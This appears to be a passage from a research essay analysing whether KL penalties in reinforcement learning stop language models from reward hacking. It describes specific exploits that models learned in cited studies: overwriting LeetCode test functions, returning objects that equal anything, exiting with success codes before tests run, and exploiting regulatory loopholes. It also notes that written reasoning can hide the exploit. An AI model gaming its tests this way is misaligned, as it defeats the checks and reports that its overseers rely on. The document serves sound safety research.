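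The policy may also have forgotten skills that training on web text does not maintain. Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT learned from answers that people had written to customers' prompts, and pretraining text contains few answers of that kind. The KL anchor kept the policy close to a model that could write them, so the anchor could have improved the ratings by preserving this skill alone.

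Even the no-replay runs had some replay in their history, because all the reinforcement learning runs started from a supervised model whose training had included 10% pretraining data. This starting model was better than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP. Replay during reinforcement learning slowed the decline but didn't stop it. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training for the 1.3B model, its scores on both tests fell slightly below GPT-3's despite the replay.

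### Four arms with the loophole open

To get the missing measurement, the experimenter plants a loophole and trains the same starting policy with neither method, with only the KL anchor, with only replay, and with both. The loophole stays open in all four runs, unlike in the two-by-two design that switches it on and off.

InstructGPT had three of these arms. The main models without replay are the anchor arm, the final models have both methods, and the run with replay at β = 0 is the replay arm. The arm with neither method seems to be missing, because the sweep without replay spaced its β values evenly on a logarithmic scale, which has no zero. That arm is realistic today, since several teams, including those behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have left out the KL penalty, according to Ackermann and colleagues.

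The invented numbers below illustrate what each explanation predicts. The policy can initially solve 60% of problems, but forgetting reduces this to 40% if neither method is used. Without suppression, the policy exploits the loophole on every problem it can't solve. Suppression cuts this to a quarter of those problems. Replay keeps the share of problems the policy can solve at 60%.

| Arm | Anchor only retains skill | Anchor only suppresses exploits | Anchor does both |
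|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | skill 40%, exploits 60% | skill 40%, exploits 60% | skill 40%, exploits 60% |
| Anchor | skill 60%, exploits 40% | skill 40%, exploits 15% | skill 60%, exploits 10% |
| Replay | skill 60%, exploits 40% | skill 60%, exploits 40% | skill 60%, exploits 40% |
| Anchor and replay | skill 60%, exploits 40% | skill 60%, exploits 10% | skill 60%, exploits 10% |

In all three columns, replay reduces exploits from 60% to 40% without penalizing them. This drop is an indirect effect of skill, but an experimenter who compared only the first two arms could mistake it for suppression. The experimenter can credit the anchor with suppression only if it reduces exploits below 40% at the same skill level.

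The most convenient test is to add the anchor to a run that already has replay, because skill is then high with or without the anchor. The exploit rate stays at 40% if the anchor only retains skill, and falls to 10% if it suppresses exploits. This comparison cannot distinguish the last two columns, but the anchor arm can, because its skill is 40% in one and 60% in the other.

Comparing the anchor arm directly with the replay arm requires tuning them to equal skill, preferably with the loophole closed so that exploitation can't affect skill. The experimenter trains an anchored policy at the chosen β, records its skill at regular intervals, and then tries several values of γ until a replay run follows the same curve. Matching only the final value is not enough, since an early loss of skill could let the policy learn the exploit before its skill recovers. The skill to match is the ability to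 do the training task, because that ability competes with the exploit and could fall without lowering scores on a general benchmark.

With β and γ fixed, the experimenter opens the loophole and trains all four arms. Skill may now differ between the anchor and replay arms, because a policy that exploits more practises the task less. Running replay at three or four values of γ would let the experimenter plot exploit rate against skill and read off replay's exploit rate at the anchored policy's skill level. If the anchor retains no skill, the matching γ is near zero, and the arm with neither method is the right comparison.

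If ordinary training already makes an exploit rarer, that exploit can be used to test in the opposite direction. An anchor should bring it back, as it did in *Wrong the Same Way*, while replay of unrelated text should not.

### What else replay changes

The design assumes that replay affects exploitation only through skill, which may be false. The same weights predict the replayed text and generate answers to training prompts, so preserving the model's predictions on replayed text can also reduce the policy's KL divergence from the reference on the training prompts. The experimenter should measure that divergence in all four arms. If the replay and anchor arms end at similar values, such as 8 and 10 nats, replay has been acting partly as an anchor, and equal exploit rates would not show that retention explains the anchor's effect.

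Replay can also weaken optimization. The fall in InstructGPT's validation reward at high γ suggests that the policy was learning less from the reward, and a policy that learns less will usually exploit less. A fifth arm that replays text unrelated to the task, such as French novels for a programming model, would be one check. If this reduced the exploit rate as much as replaying code did, retained programming skill could not explain the reduction.

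Replay sometimes adds skill as well as preserving it. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replaying generic text during supervised fine-tuning helped 150-million-parameter models learn the new task as well as they would have with up to 1.87 times as much task data. In 8-billion-parameter models, it raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, the replay arm could end up more skilled than the reference policy and exploit less for that reason. Matching the arms on measured skill, instead of assuming that replay restores the starting level, controls for this difference.

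Replay restores unwanted behaviors from pretraining along with old skills. GPT-3's 1.3B model gave truthful and informative answers to 19.3% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning with only the KL anchor raised this to 52.4%, but adding replay lowered it to 28.5%. The effect was smaller in the 175B model, which scored 75.2% without replay and 68.9% with it.

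An exploit can be one of those habits. Public code includes programs that hard-code the expected answers to their tests, and replaying them would train the model on the behavior that the experiment is meant to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much such examples can matter, although it tested them in supervised training before reinforcement learning, not in replay. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to exploit a planted loophole after supervised training on data that contained some exploits. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero. An experimenter should search the replayed text for the planted exploit and remove it, or at least report how common it is.

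Finally, every arm has to train stably at the chosen learning rate. If only the replay runs were stable, the arm with neither method would collapse, and replay would seem to have preserved skills that would not have been lost at a lower learning rate.

### Replaying supervised data

Many developers have no access to the pretraining data of the model they train. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Safe RLHF* with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers, so they computed the replay term on the Alpaca instruction data instead. Over three rounds of training, they lowered γ from 8 to 2 and then to 1, and kept β at 0.1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the same substitution for the same reason.

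Replaying fine-tuning answers is a poor control because it acts much like the KL anchor. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the reference policy was Alpaca-7B, which had been fine-tuned on the same answers that the replay term used, so both terms pulled the policy toward similar behavior on similar prompts. In later rounds, the anchor was the previous round's policy, while replay still pulled toward the original answers.

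Supervised data can also penalize an exploit directly. Suppose 1% of the replayed examples are prompts on which the loophole works, each paired with an honest answer. If exploitation reduces the probability of those answers from nearly 1 to 0.001, the loss on each one rises by 6.9 nats, or about 0.07 nats averaged over all the replayed examples. With γ at 27.8, that is a penalty of 1.9 points of reward, which could be enough to stop the exploit.

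Replaying text that the model generated raises the same issue. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and proposes samples from the model as a substitute when that data is unavailable. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of examples from the base model's published post-training data and examples generated by the unmodified model. Training on samples from the unmodified model minimizes the forward KL from that model, by the same identity as before with the reference policy in place of D. If the samples are open-ended text, this may still be a fair substitute for replaying pretraining data. If they are answers to the training prompts, it is another KL anchor to the reference policy, with the KL taken in the forward direction.

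In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how similar a KL penalty and replay can be. They trained models on examples of exploits under one system message (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request) and measured how often the models exploited tests under other system messages. To stop the behavior from spreading, they added either a forward KL penalty or replay of the original model's responses, both applied without a system message.

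| Model | Neither | Forward KL penalty | Replay of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

Neither method suppressed the exploit under the message used in training, where exploit rates stayed at 74% or more, but both kept it out of other contexts. A penalty can therefore affect exploitation on prompts it was never applied to.

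Replay text that resembles the training task rehearses the relevant skill best, but it is also the most likely to act as an anchor. For a programming task, a reasonable compromise would be ordinary code and coding problems that mention neither the tests nor the function that runs them.

### Models with little to forget

A replay arm can't show whether replay helps retention if the arm with neither replay nor a KL penalty keeps its skills anyway. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters without replay. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points. On their reward model's scale, a 0.1-point difference means people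 would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time.

After training on conversations, the small models scored much lower on standard language tests. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The training also lowered the programming scores of small code models and raised those of large ones. Bai and colleagues point out that people had given their feedback on the 52B model's answers, which may have put the smaller models at a disadvantage.

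Without replay, the 175B InstructGPT model lost 18 points on SQuAD, so size alone does not explain why InstructGPT needed replay. The choice of tests may be part of the reason. Bai and colleagues tested knowledge, common sense and sentence completion, but did not include translation, SQuAD or DROP. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test that both groups used, the 175B InstructGPT model without replay lost only about 3 points.

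Bai and colleagues also found signs of exploitation in this nearly unanchored training. They split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Some earlier policies had learned to answer almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Evidently, large models that kept their benchmark skills could still over-optimize a reward. However, the two reward models probably shared some errors, and nobody set a rate for the exploit.

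In more recent experiments, models also forgot little under reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that models trained on a series of tasks lost 2.3% on earlier tasks with GRPO and 10.4% with supervised fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a negligible loss of instruction-following in several models after reinforcement learning.

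*Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites a less reassuring result, in which models forgot between 6.4% and 56.1% of certain mathematical abilities under supervised or reinforcement learning. These abilities had appeared partway through training and then disappeared, so pretraining replay would not rehearse them, and an anchor would hold the policy near a model that never had them.

### Planted loopholes without a replay arm

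Zhao and colleagues also ran two of the four arms with a planted loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems with the replaceable test function. After 200 updates they tested the policies on 150 new problems. These are averages over three runs, under the system message used in training:

| Training | Problems solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No anchor | 45.4% | 49.8% |
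| Anchor on the training prompts, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Anchor on prompts without a system message | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary anchor probably didn't reduce exploitation by preserving skill. The unanchored policy solved more problems than the policy it started from, and at least as many as the anchored one, yet it exploited the loophole half the time. It may be able to solve even more, because the loophole was open during the test and it may have exploited some problems it could have solved. The anchor suppressed the exploit, but it also prevented most of the learning. The suppression may not have lasted, because at β = 0.05 the penalty for always exploiting would be only about 0.35 points here, well below the gain of about 2 points in rescaled reward.

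The anchor in the last row put no penalty on the training prompts, but it removed the exploit there while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Even a weight of 0.01 kept the exploit rate at or below 0.7%, except under a message that explained the loophole and encouraged its use, where the rate was 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the anchor discouraged exploits across contexts and so left fewer for training to reinforce. Replay of closely related text could suppress exploits in the same way, which is a risk when designing a replay arm.

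A replay arm would have little forgetting to prevent on these problems. It would be more informative in the environment of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where models can overwrite the code that evaluates their programs. After training with no countermeasure, Phi-4-mini exploited this access 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. When the researchers removed the access, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of LeetCode problems, respectively.

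Replaying ordinary code during training would help show whether the models use the exploit because they have lost the skill to solve the problems or out of habit. If replay kept the solution rate high and exploits became rare, lost skill would be a large part of the cause. If the models could still solve the problems with the loophole closed but exploited it almost every time it was open, retaining the skill would not prevent the exploit, and any benefit from an anchor would have to come from suppressing it.

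## Whether anchoring prevents an exploit or delays it

A KL anchor that slows all learning also slows the learning of an exploit, so a short anchored run can end with few exploits even if a longer one would end with many. The direct evidence comes mostly from weak anchors and suggests that they delay exploits at best. In experiments published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models learned to use planted loopholes both with and without a KL penalty. The models could solve almost none of the problems honestly, so lost skill can't explain much of this result.

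### Three histories behind a low exploit rate

Zhao and colleagues' anchored model replaced the LeetCode tests in 0.0% of its answers after 200 updates, compared with 49.8% for the unanchored model. The anchored policy may never have sampled a working exploit, so training had no exploit to reinforce. It may have found the exploit late and might have reached a high rate with more training. Or it may have sampled exploits regularly without using them more often, because the KL penalty offset their reward. Only in this last case did the anchor suppress an exploit that the policy had found.

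The invented figures below are for an anchored policy that produces 256 outputs per step. In the last column, the policy starts with an exploit rate of 5%, but the reference policy is unchanged.

| History | Exploits sampled by step 200 | Exploit rate at step 200 | Exploit rate at step 1,000 | Rate at step 1,000, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never found | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Found late | 3 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
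| Found but not reinforced | 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exploit rate at step 200 is nearly the same in every row. Counting individual exploits, training for longer, and starting from a policy that has already learned the exploit each provide information that this rate does not.

### Time to the first exploit

If a policy uses an exploit with probability p on each output, the chance that the exploit never appears in n outputs is about e^(−pn). A run of 200 steps with 256 outputs per step produces 51,200 outputs. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear 0.5 times on average, and 60% of runs would never sample it. Three anchored runs would all miss it 22% of the time by luck alone.

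Anchored and unanchored runs start from the same policy, so the anchor can't affect discovery of the exploit until training has changed that policy. After that, the anchor may make discovery less likely by stopping the policy from drifting towards the exploit, but it may also make discovery more likely by preserving rare behaviour that unanchored training would have eliminated before it earned any reward.

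Experimenters should record the step of the first successful exploit in every run. If a run ends at step 200 without one, they should record "later than step 200" rather than "never". Leaving such runs out of the average would make discovery look faster than it was.

A low initial rate of accepted wrong answers gives little protection once the exploit emerges in training. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse completely even when the faulty checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. A checker with a different fault, which let it accept sums close to the right answer, accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50.

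### Growth after discovery

To separate discovery of an exploit from its reinforcement, experimenters can plot the log-odds of exploiting against the number of steps since the first successful exploit. If the anchored and unanchored curves coincide, the anchor changed only the time at which the policy found the exploit. If the anchored curve is shallower but keeps rising, the anchor is delaying the exploit. If the anchored curve levels off at a low rate, the anchor is limiting it.

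The formula for the best anchored policy gives a rough estimate of where the curve should level off. Suppose the reference policy exploits 0.1% of the time and almost never solves the problem honestly. If an exploit scores 2 points more than a failure, which is roughly the gap after GRPO's rescaling, the best anchored policy exploits nearly 100% of the time at β = 0.1, 44% at β = 0.3 and 5% at β = 0.5. A low exploit rate at β = 0.1 would therefore suggest that training had not finished, or that something outside the formula was suppressing the exploit. The same applies to Zhao and colleagues' run, which used β = 0.05.

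The exploit rate can plateau above zero even when the anchor works as the theory predicts, because on each prompt the policy can keep the reference policy's mix of exploits and equally rewarded honest solutions.

A flat exploit rate doesn't by itself establish a plateau, because the rate is also flat near zero before it starts to rise. A sensible rule is to train anchored policies for several times as long as the slowest unanchored run took to start exploiting, and to check that the KL divergence has also stopped rising. This can take a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and usually another 32 for the reasoning judge.

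A delay can still be useful to a developer who knows when to stop, as the early-stopping result from the gold-model experiments suggests.

### Starting policies that know the exploit

*Countdown-Code* shows how often models fail to use an exploit only because they haven't discovered it. Its models had to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and they could edit both the problem file and the test file. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

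The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained an exploit, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six still began with exploit rates near zero, but most started to exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the examples, so something other than lack of exposure probably kept it from exploiting.

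The share of exploits in the examples affected how quickly some models learned to exploit and the final exploit rate of others. With 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it got there sooner with a larger share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones. Early in training, larger shares would have produced higher exploit rates in both models. An anchor could likewise delay an exploit in one model and limit it in another.

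A model can know about an exploit without trying it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned these exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, up from 0% to 7% before this training. During reinforcement learning without hints, both Olmo models learned to exploit, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its two runs. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned them.

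None of the runs without hints had a KL penalty. If the GPT-OSS runs had been the anchored arm of an experiment, someone could easily have credited the anchor with preventing the exploit.

If experimenters teach the starting policy an exploit and also use that policy as the reference, the exploit is no longer rare under the reference, so the anchor penalizes it less. They can avoid this by starting from the taught policy but keeping the original model as the reference. With either reference, they can measure how often the starting policy attempts the exploit before training.

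### The UK AI Security Institute runs

In their main comparison of KL penalties, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. The exploits were returning an object that counts as equal to anything, quitting with a success code before the tests ran, and adding a file that changed how the tests were reported. They trained four models with KL penalties of β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to exploit at most of these values. In further runs with β up to 0.1, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned the exploits faster at smaller values. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, exploit rates were similar at β = 0 and β = 0.02.

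In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison between no penalty and β = 0.02 on problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. It used three seeds for Olmo-3-32B and one run per condition for Qwen-2.5-32B. Models learned to exploit with and without the penalty. Both posts plot exploit rates over training but don't list final values, so they are better evidence that the exploit emerged in both conditions than that it became equally common.

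The models had so little honest skill to keep that the comparison tests suppression almost exclusively. Even if the anchor had preserved all of that skill, honest solutions could have replaced exploits on at most 2% of attempts, so skill retention could not have explained a large fall in the exploit rate. At β = 0.02, the anchor did not stop the exploit from emerging.

However, the conditions were unfavourable to the anchor. Exploits were almost the only way to earn the main reward, and the prompt described them, which probably made them more likely under the reference policy. The penalty was small, at about 2% to 3% of the training loss. Even if the reference policy had exploited only 0.1% of the time, the penalty for always exploiting would have been 6.9 × 0.02 = 0.14 points, against a rescaled gain of about 2. These runs are good evidence that a weak anchor cannot prevent a known exploit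 when little else earns reward, but they don't test a strong anchor.

The penalty also made the models' written reasoning less likely to reflect the exploit. In Qwen-2.5-32B, mismatches rose from about 70% to nearly 100%, so experimenters need to count exploits from the submitted code rather than the reasoning.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues trained models to write strategies for 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of which came from real regulations with the later amendments removed. A second model worked out the consequences of each strategy and scored them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next prompt and continued training.

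The tests of KL anchoring used three of the real regulations, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The score is recall, the share of removed amendments for which the model found a matching loophole.

| β | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |

The anchor made little difference, with no trend as β increased. Each regulation is scored in steps of 0.1, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.67 is one step on one regulation.

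Recall counts every loophole the model has found, however rarely it appears afterwards, so an anchor could greatly reduce how often a policy exploits a loophole without changing recall. The added rules also stop training from reinforcing the same loophole repeatedly.

The anchor could not have reduced discovery by much. Across all 32 real regulations, sampling from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning, so a policy held exactly at its starting point could presumably still find most of them. The unanchored baseline also ran for only 10 iterations, which may have been too few for differences to build up. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 iterations on five regulations, without testing anchors, the models kept finding new loopholes throughout.

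A different kind of penalty more clearly delayed exploits. The researchers multiplied the points that strategies lost for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on total recall.

### Exploits that fade and return

Even an exploit that has nearly disappeared may come back. In Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (first posted in April 2026), models could rewrite their own tests. Their early attempts to exploit this failed for about 10 steps because they wrote tests that their own programs could not pass. An honest stage followed and lasted until about step 25. After that, the models replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail, and exploits took over.

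The same three stages appeared in five runs of each model. Every run used β = 0.001, so the study did not compare anchors. An experimenter who stopped at step 20 would have seen exploit attempts fall and could have credited the KL penalty, although most of the successful exploits came later.

The length of the honest stage depended on how much reward the model received for honest solutions. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. The researchers also limited the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest stage in both models.

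An anchor that preserved skill could therefore delay or even prevent the exploit's return without effectively penalizing the exploit. Experimenters could test for this by capping the number of rewarded honest solutions per step at the same level in anchored and unanchored runs, low enough that both always reach the cap. If the anchored policies still returned to the exploit later than the unanchored ones, a difference in that number could not be the reason.

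Other exploits fade because training breaks down. Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to near zero in several long runs, and the model later learned to exploit again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this. In such a run, the exploit rate could be low because the policy is getting almost no reward, so experimenters should plot total reward beside the exploit rate.

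An exploit can also fade as skill grows. *Wrong the Same Way* implies that a shared wrong answer can spread while few outputs pass the checker and then decline once most do. A short run would show only the rise and could overstate the final exploit rate.

### How many runs are enough

Runs with the same settings often end up exploiting either nearly all the time or hardly at all. Sampling 1,000 outputs from one run gives a precise estimate of that run's exploit rate but little information about other seeds. The run is therefore the unit of analysis, and three runs with 1,000 outputs each count as three observations when comparing anchors.

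Suppose all three unanchored runs exploit and none of three anchored runs does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the anchor made no difference. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs exploit. One matches this result and one is the reverse, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. The same complete split would give p = 2/70 ≈ 0.03 with four runs per arm and p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008 with five.

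| Runs per arm | p if every unanchored run exploits and no anchored run does | p if one anchored run also exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |

With three runs per arm, even a perfect split can't reach p < 0.05. Four runs per arm can, but only without a single exception, so five is a reasonable minimum when unanchored runs exploit reliably. Comparing the order in which runs begin to exploit doesn't help with three runs per arm, because an exact rank test also has a minimum p of 0.10 at that size.

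More runs are needed when unanchored training produces the exploit only some of the time, as it did in 60% of runs on the easier LeetCode problems. If the exploit appears in 3 of 5 unanchored runs and 0 of 5 anchored runs, p = 0.17. With 6 of 10 and 0 of 10, p = 0.01.

Averages can hide the same problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, one extreme run raised the mean exploit share of ten runs above the starting level. Experimenters should publish the result of every run.

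The number of runs also limits what we can conclude when an anchor fails. If three anchored runs all learn the exploit, as the Olmo-3-32B runs did, we can say with 95% confidence only that the anchor prevents the exploit in at most 63% of runs. An anchor that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row with probability one in eight. Ten failures out of ten would lower the limit to 26%.

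## Which published experiments meet these standards

The designs described so far lead to eight standards for an experiment on KL anchoring. As of December 2026, none of the twelve studies scored in the table fully meets more than four. None of them both counts exploits by a fixed rule and includes an arm that retains skill without penalizing exploits. An experiment that met all eight standards would need 40 training runs and about 480 GPU-hours.

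### The eight standards

1. A fixed rule labels exploits, and the study reports how often they occur.
2. Some policies train with the loophole closed and everything else unchanged.
3. Some policies train with the anchor and others without it, from the same starting policy.
4. The study compares those policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.
5. A true reward that stays out of training scores every policy.
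6. A separate test measures skill where exploits earn nothing.
7. One arm retains skill by a method that does not penalize exploits directly, such as pretraining replay.
8. Each arm has at least five runs with different random seeds.

"Partly" means a study meets the standard in only some of its arms or meets only a weaker version of it, such as two to four runs per arm. "Unclear" means there is no confirmed answer. The marks for AlphaStar and Video PreTraining are less certain than the others.

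| Study | 1. Exploit labelled | 2. Loophole closed | 3. Anchor on and off | 4. Equal KL | 5. Hidden true reward | 6. Skill test | 7. Retention-only arm | 8. Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
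| Wołczyk and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Video PreTraining | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| AlphaStar | No | No | Unclear | No | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Ackermann and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| LeetCode test replacement (Wong and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
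| *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, LeetCode runs | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Simulated regulations (Liu, Mou and colleagues) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Wrong the Same Way* | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Most of these studies set out to answer a different question, so a row of "No" marks is not a criticism of the work.

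### The marks most open to argument

No study fully meets the second standard, and the five "Partly" marks have different causes. Laidlaw and colleagues used no anchor when they trained on the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues used a rule-based reward that had its own loophole, in the points for format. In the LeetCode environment, the version without the loophole also has a different prompt. Wołczyk and colleagues closed a possible loophole in their robotic task before training, so they have no runs with it open.

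In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen closed one of two loopholes at a time, in runs that did not vary the anchor. Their checker accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, plus a second wrong answer that differed from prompt to prompt. Closing either loophole removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy reached 0.987 after they removed the shared answer and 0.909 after they removed the varying ones. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. A condition that closes only some of the loopholes is therefore a poor control, because those left open may be the ones that lower accuracy most.

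Only Gao and colleagues fully meet the standard on equal KL. Ackermann and colleagues plotted summarization runs against KL, but did not include one without a penalty. They also have a less direct comparison, from chat models trained on preferences supplied by GPT-4.1 Nano. They stopped each run early according to its win rate in training, and the anchored models still did better:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No anchor | KL anchor |
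|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If an anchor were only a substitute for early stopping, most of this advantage should have disappeared. However, Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of β and kept the best, which favours the anchored runs. The same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so some of the gain could come from fitting that model's preferences.

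InstructGPT gets "Partly" for its true reward because human raters can be fooled. OpenAI collected ratings from people who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the other raters did. The model therefore probably had not just learned the tastes of particular raters, but a trick that works on most people would still have gone unnoticed.

Ackermann and colleagues came close to a "Partly" on skill. They split accuracy on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, by the model's initial performance in each category. In the weakest categories, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps of unregularized training, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. However, those runs had no KL-anchored counterpart, and accuracy still ended above where it started.

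Wołczyk and colleagues ran at least 20 seeds of every method on the robotic task. Kickstarting, their closest equivalent to a KL anchor, failed on that task and they left it out of the published results, so the 20 seeds support the comparison between cloning and plain fine-tuning. The LeetCode researchers reported an exploit rate of 60% of runs on their easier problems, so they must have run at least five seeds, but all of these used the same β.

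### Exploits in one group of studies, skills in another

Four studies in the table label exploits by a fixed rule. Three of them vary the anchor but have no separate skill test. The fourth, on LeetCode, tests skill with the loophole closed, but every run has the same negligible anchor. Outside the table, neither *From Rebound to Remedy* nor *SimHack* compares anchors.

InstructGPT and the fine-tuning experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues are the only two studies with a retention-only arm. They also have the best skill tests, but neither counts exploits. Video PreTraining shows the largest benefit from an anchor but fully meets only one standard.

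This division probably follows from what each group wanted to learn. An exploit would spoil a study of forgetting because a low score could then have two causes. Researchers who plant a loophole want a model that finds it quickly, and they have mostly used short programming or arithmetic tasks, where language models seem to forget little. An experiment that separates the two explanations needs a task on which unanchored training produces both forgetting and exploits, and finding one may be harder than funding the experiment.

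### Completing the studies that exist

Some of the missing pieces would be easy to add. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code, and their crossed comparison mainly lacks anchored training on the true reward. Adding that for one type of anchor at one strength would take five more runs per simulator. In the traffic simulator, flagging any car that stands on the on-ramp for more than a set time would also give an exploit rate.

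The multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* could meet all eight standards. The code is public, and every experiment runs on an ordinary processor without a GPU. The code already computes the KL divergence exactly for the penalty, so comparing runs at equal KL only requires recording it. A checker that accepts only correct answers would close the loophole. To add a skill that the model could forget, an experimenter could apply reinforcement learning to 32 of the 64 multiplication problems and keep the other 32 for the skill test. The anchor would apply to the first 32 problems and replay to the other 32. The model is too small for its results to establish anything about language models, but the experiment would be a good way to find mistakes in the analysis before paying for larger runs.

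By contrast, the strength of Wołczyk and colleagues' robotic task is that forgetting is severe and well measured. It already has two experimental arms that rehearse old skills, one through cloning and the other by keeping 10,000 steps from the old tasks in the agent's memory, where they take up a tenth of the space. Cutting the stage-completion bonus multiplier from 1.5 to well below 1 could reopen the loophole that Wołczyk and colleagues closed. A run takes about 48 hours on eight processor cores, so 40 runs would take roughly 15,000 core-hours.

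There are two obstacles. Nobody has shown that an agent would learn to stop just short of success, and access to the next stage's rewards gives it an incentive to finish. An ordinary anchor would also probably fail, as kickstarting did, unless the reference policy had some ability at all four stages.

### The smallest complete experiment with a language model

The LeetCode environment is the best place to start. The exploit there is rare at first and easy to detect, and Qwen3-4B reliably learns it. The experiment has eight conditions, with five runs of each:

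| Arm | Loophole open | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| KL anchor | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| Replay | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| KL anchor and replay | 5 runs | 5 runs |

The prompts are identical throughout, and the two columns differ only in whether the software accepts a replacement test function. One anchor arm is enough because an occupancy anchor is the same as an ordinary one when a model writes a single answer.

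In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a KL coefficient of β = 0.05 kept Qwen3-4B from exploiting this loophole, so that value is a sensible first choice. In theory, an anchor this weak should eventually fail, and longer runs would show whether it does.

Alibaba has not published Qwen3's pretraining data, so replay would have to use ordinary public code that has been searched for the exploit. A model with open training data, such as one of the Olmo family, would allow true pretraining replay, but the experimenter would first have to check that the model learns this exploit.

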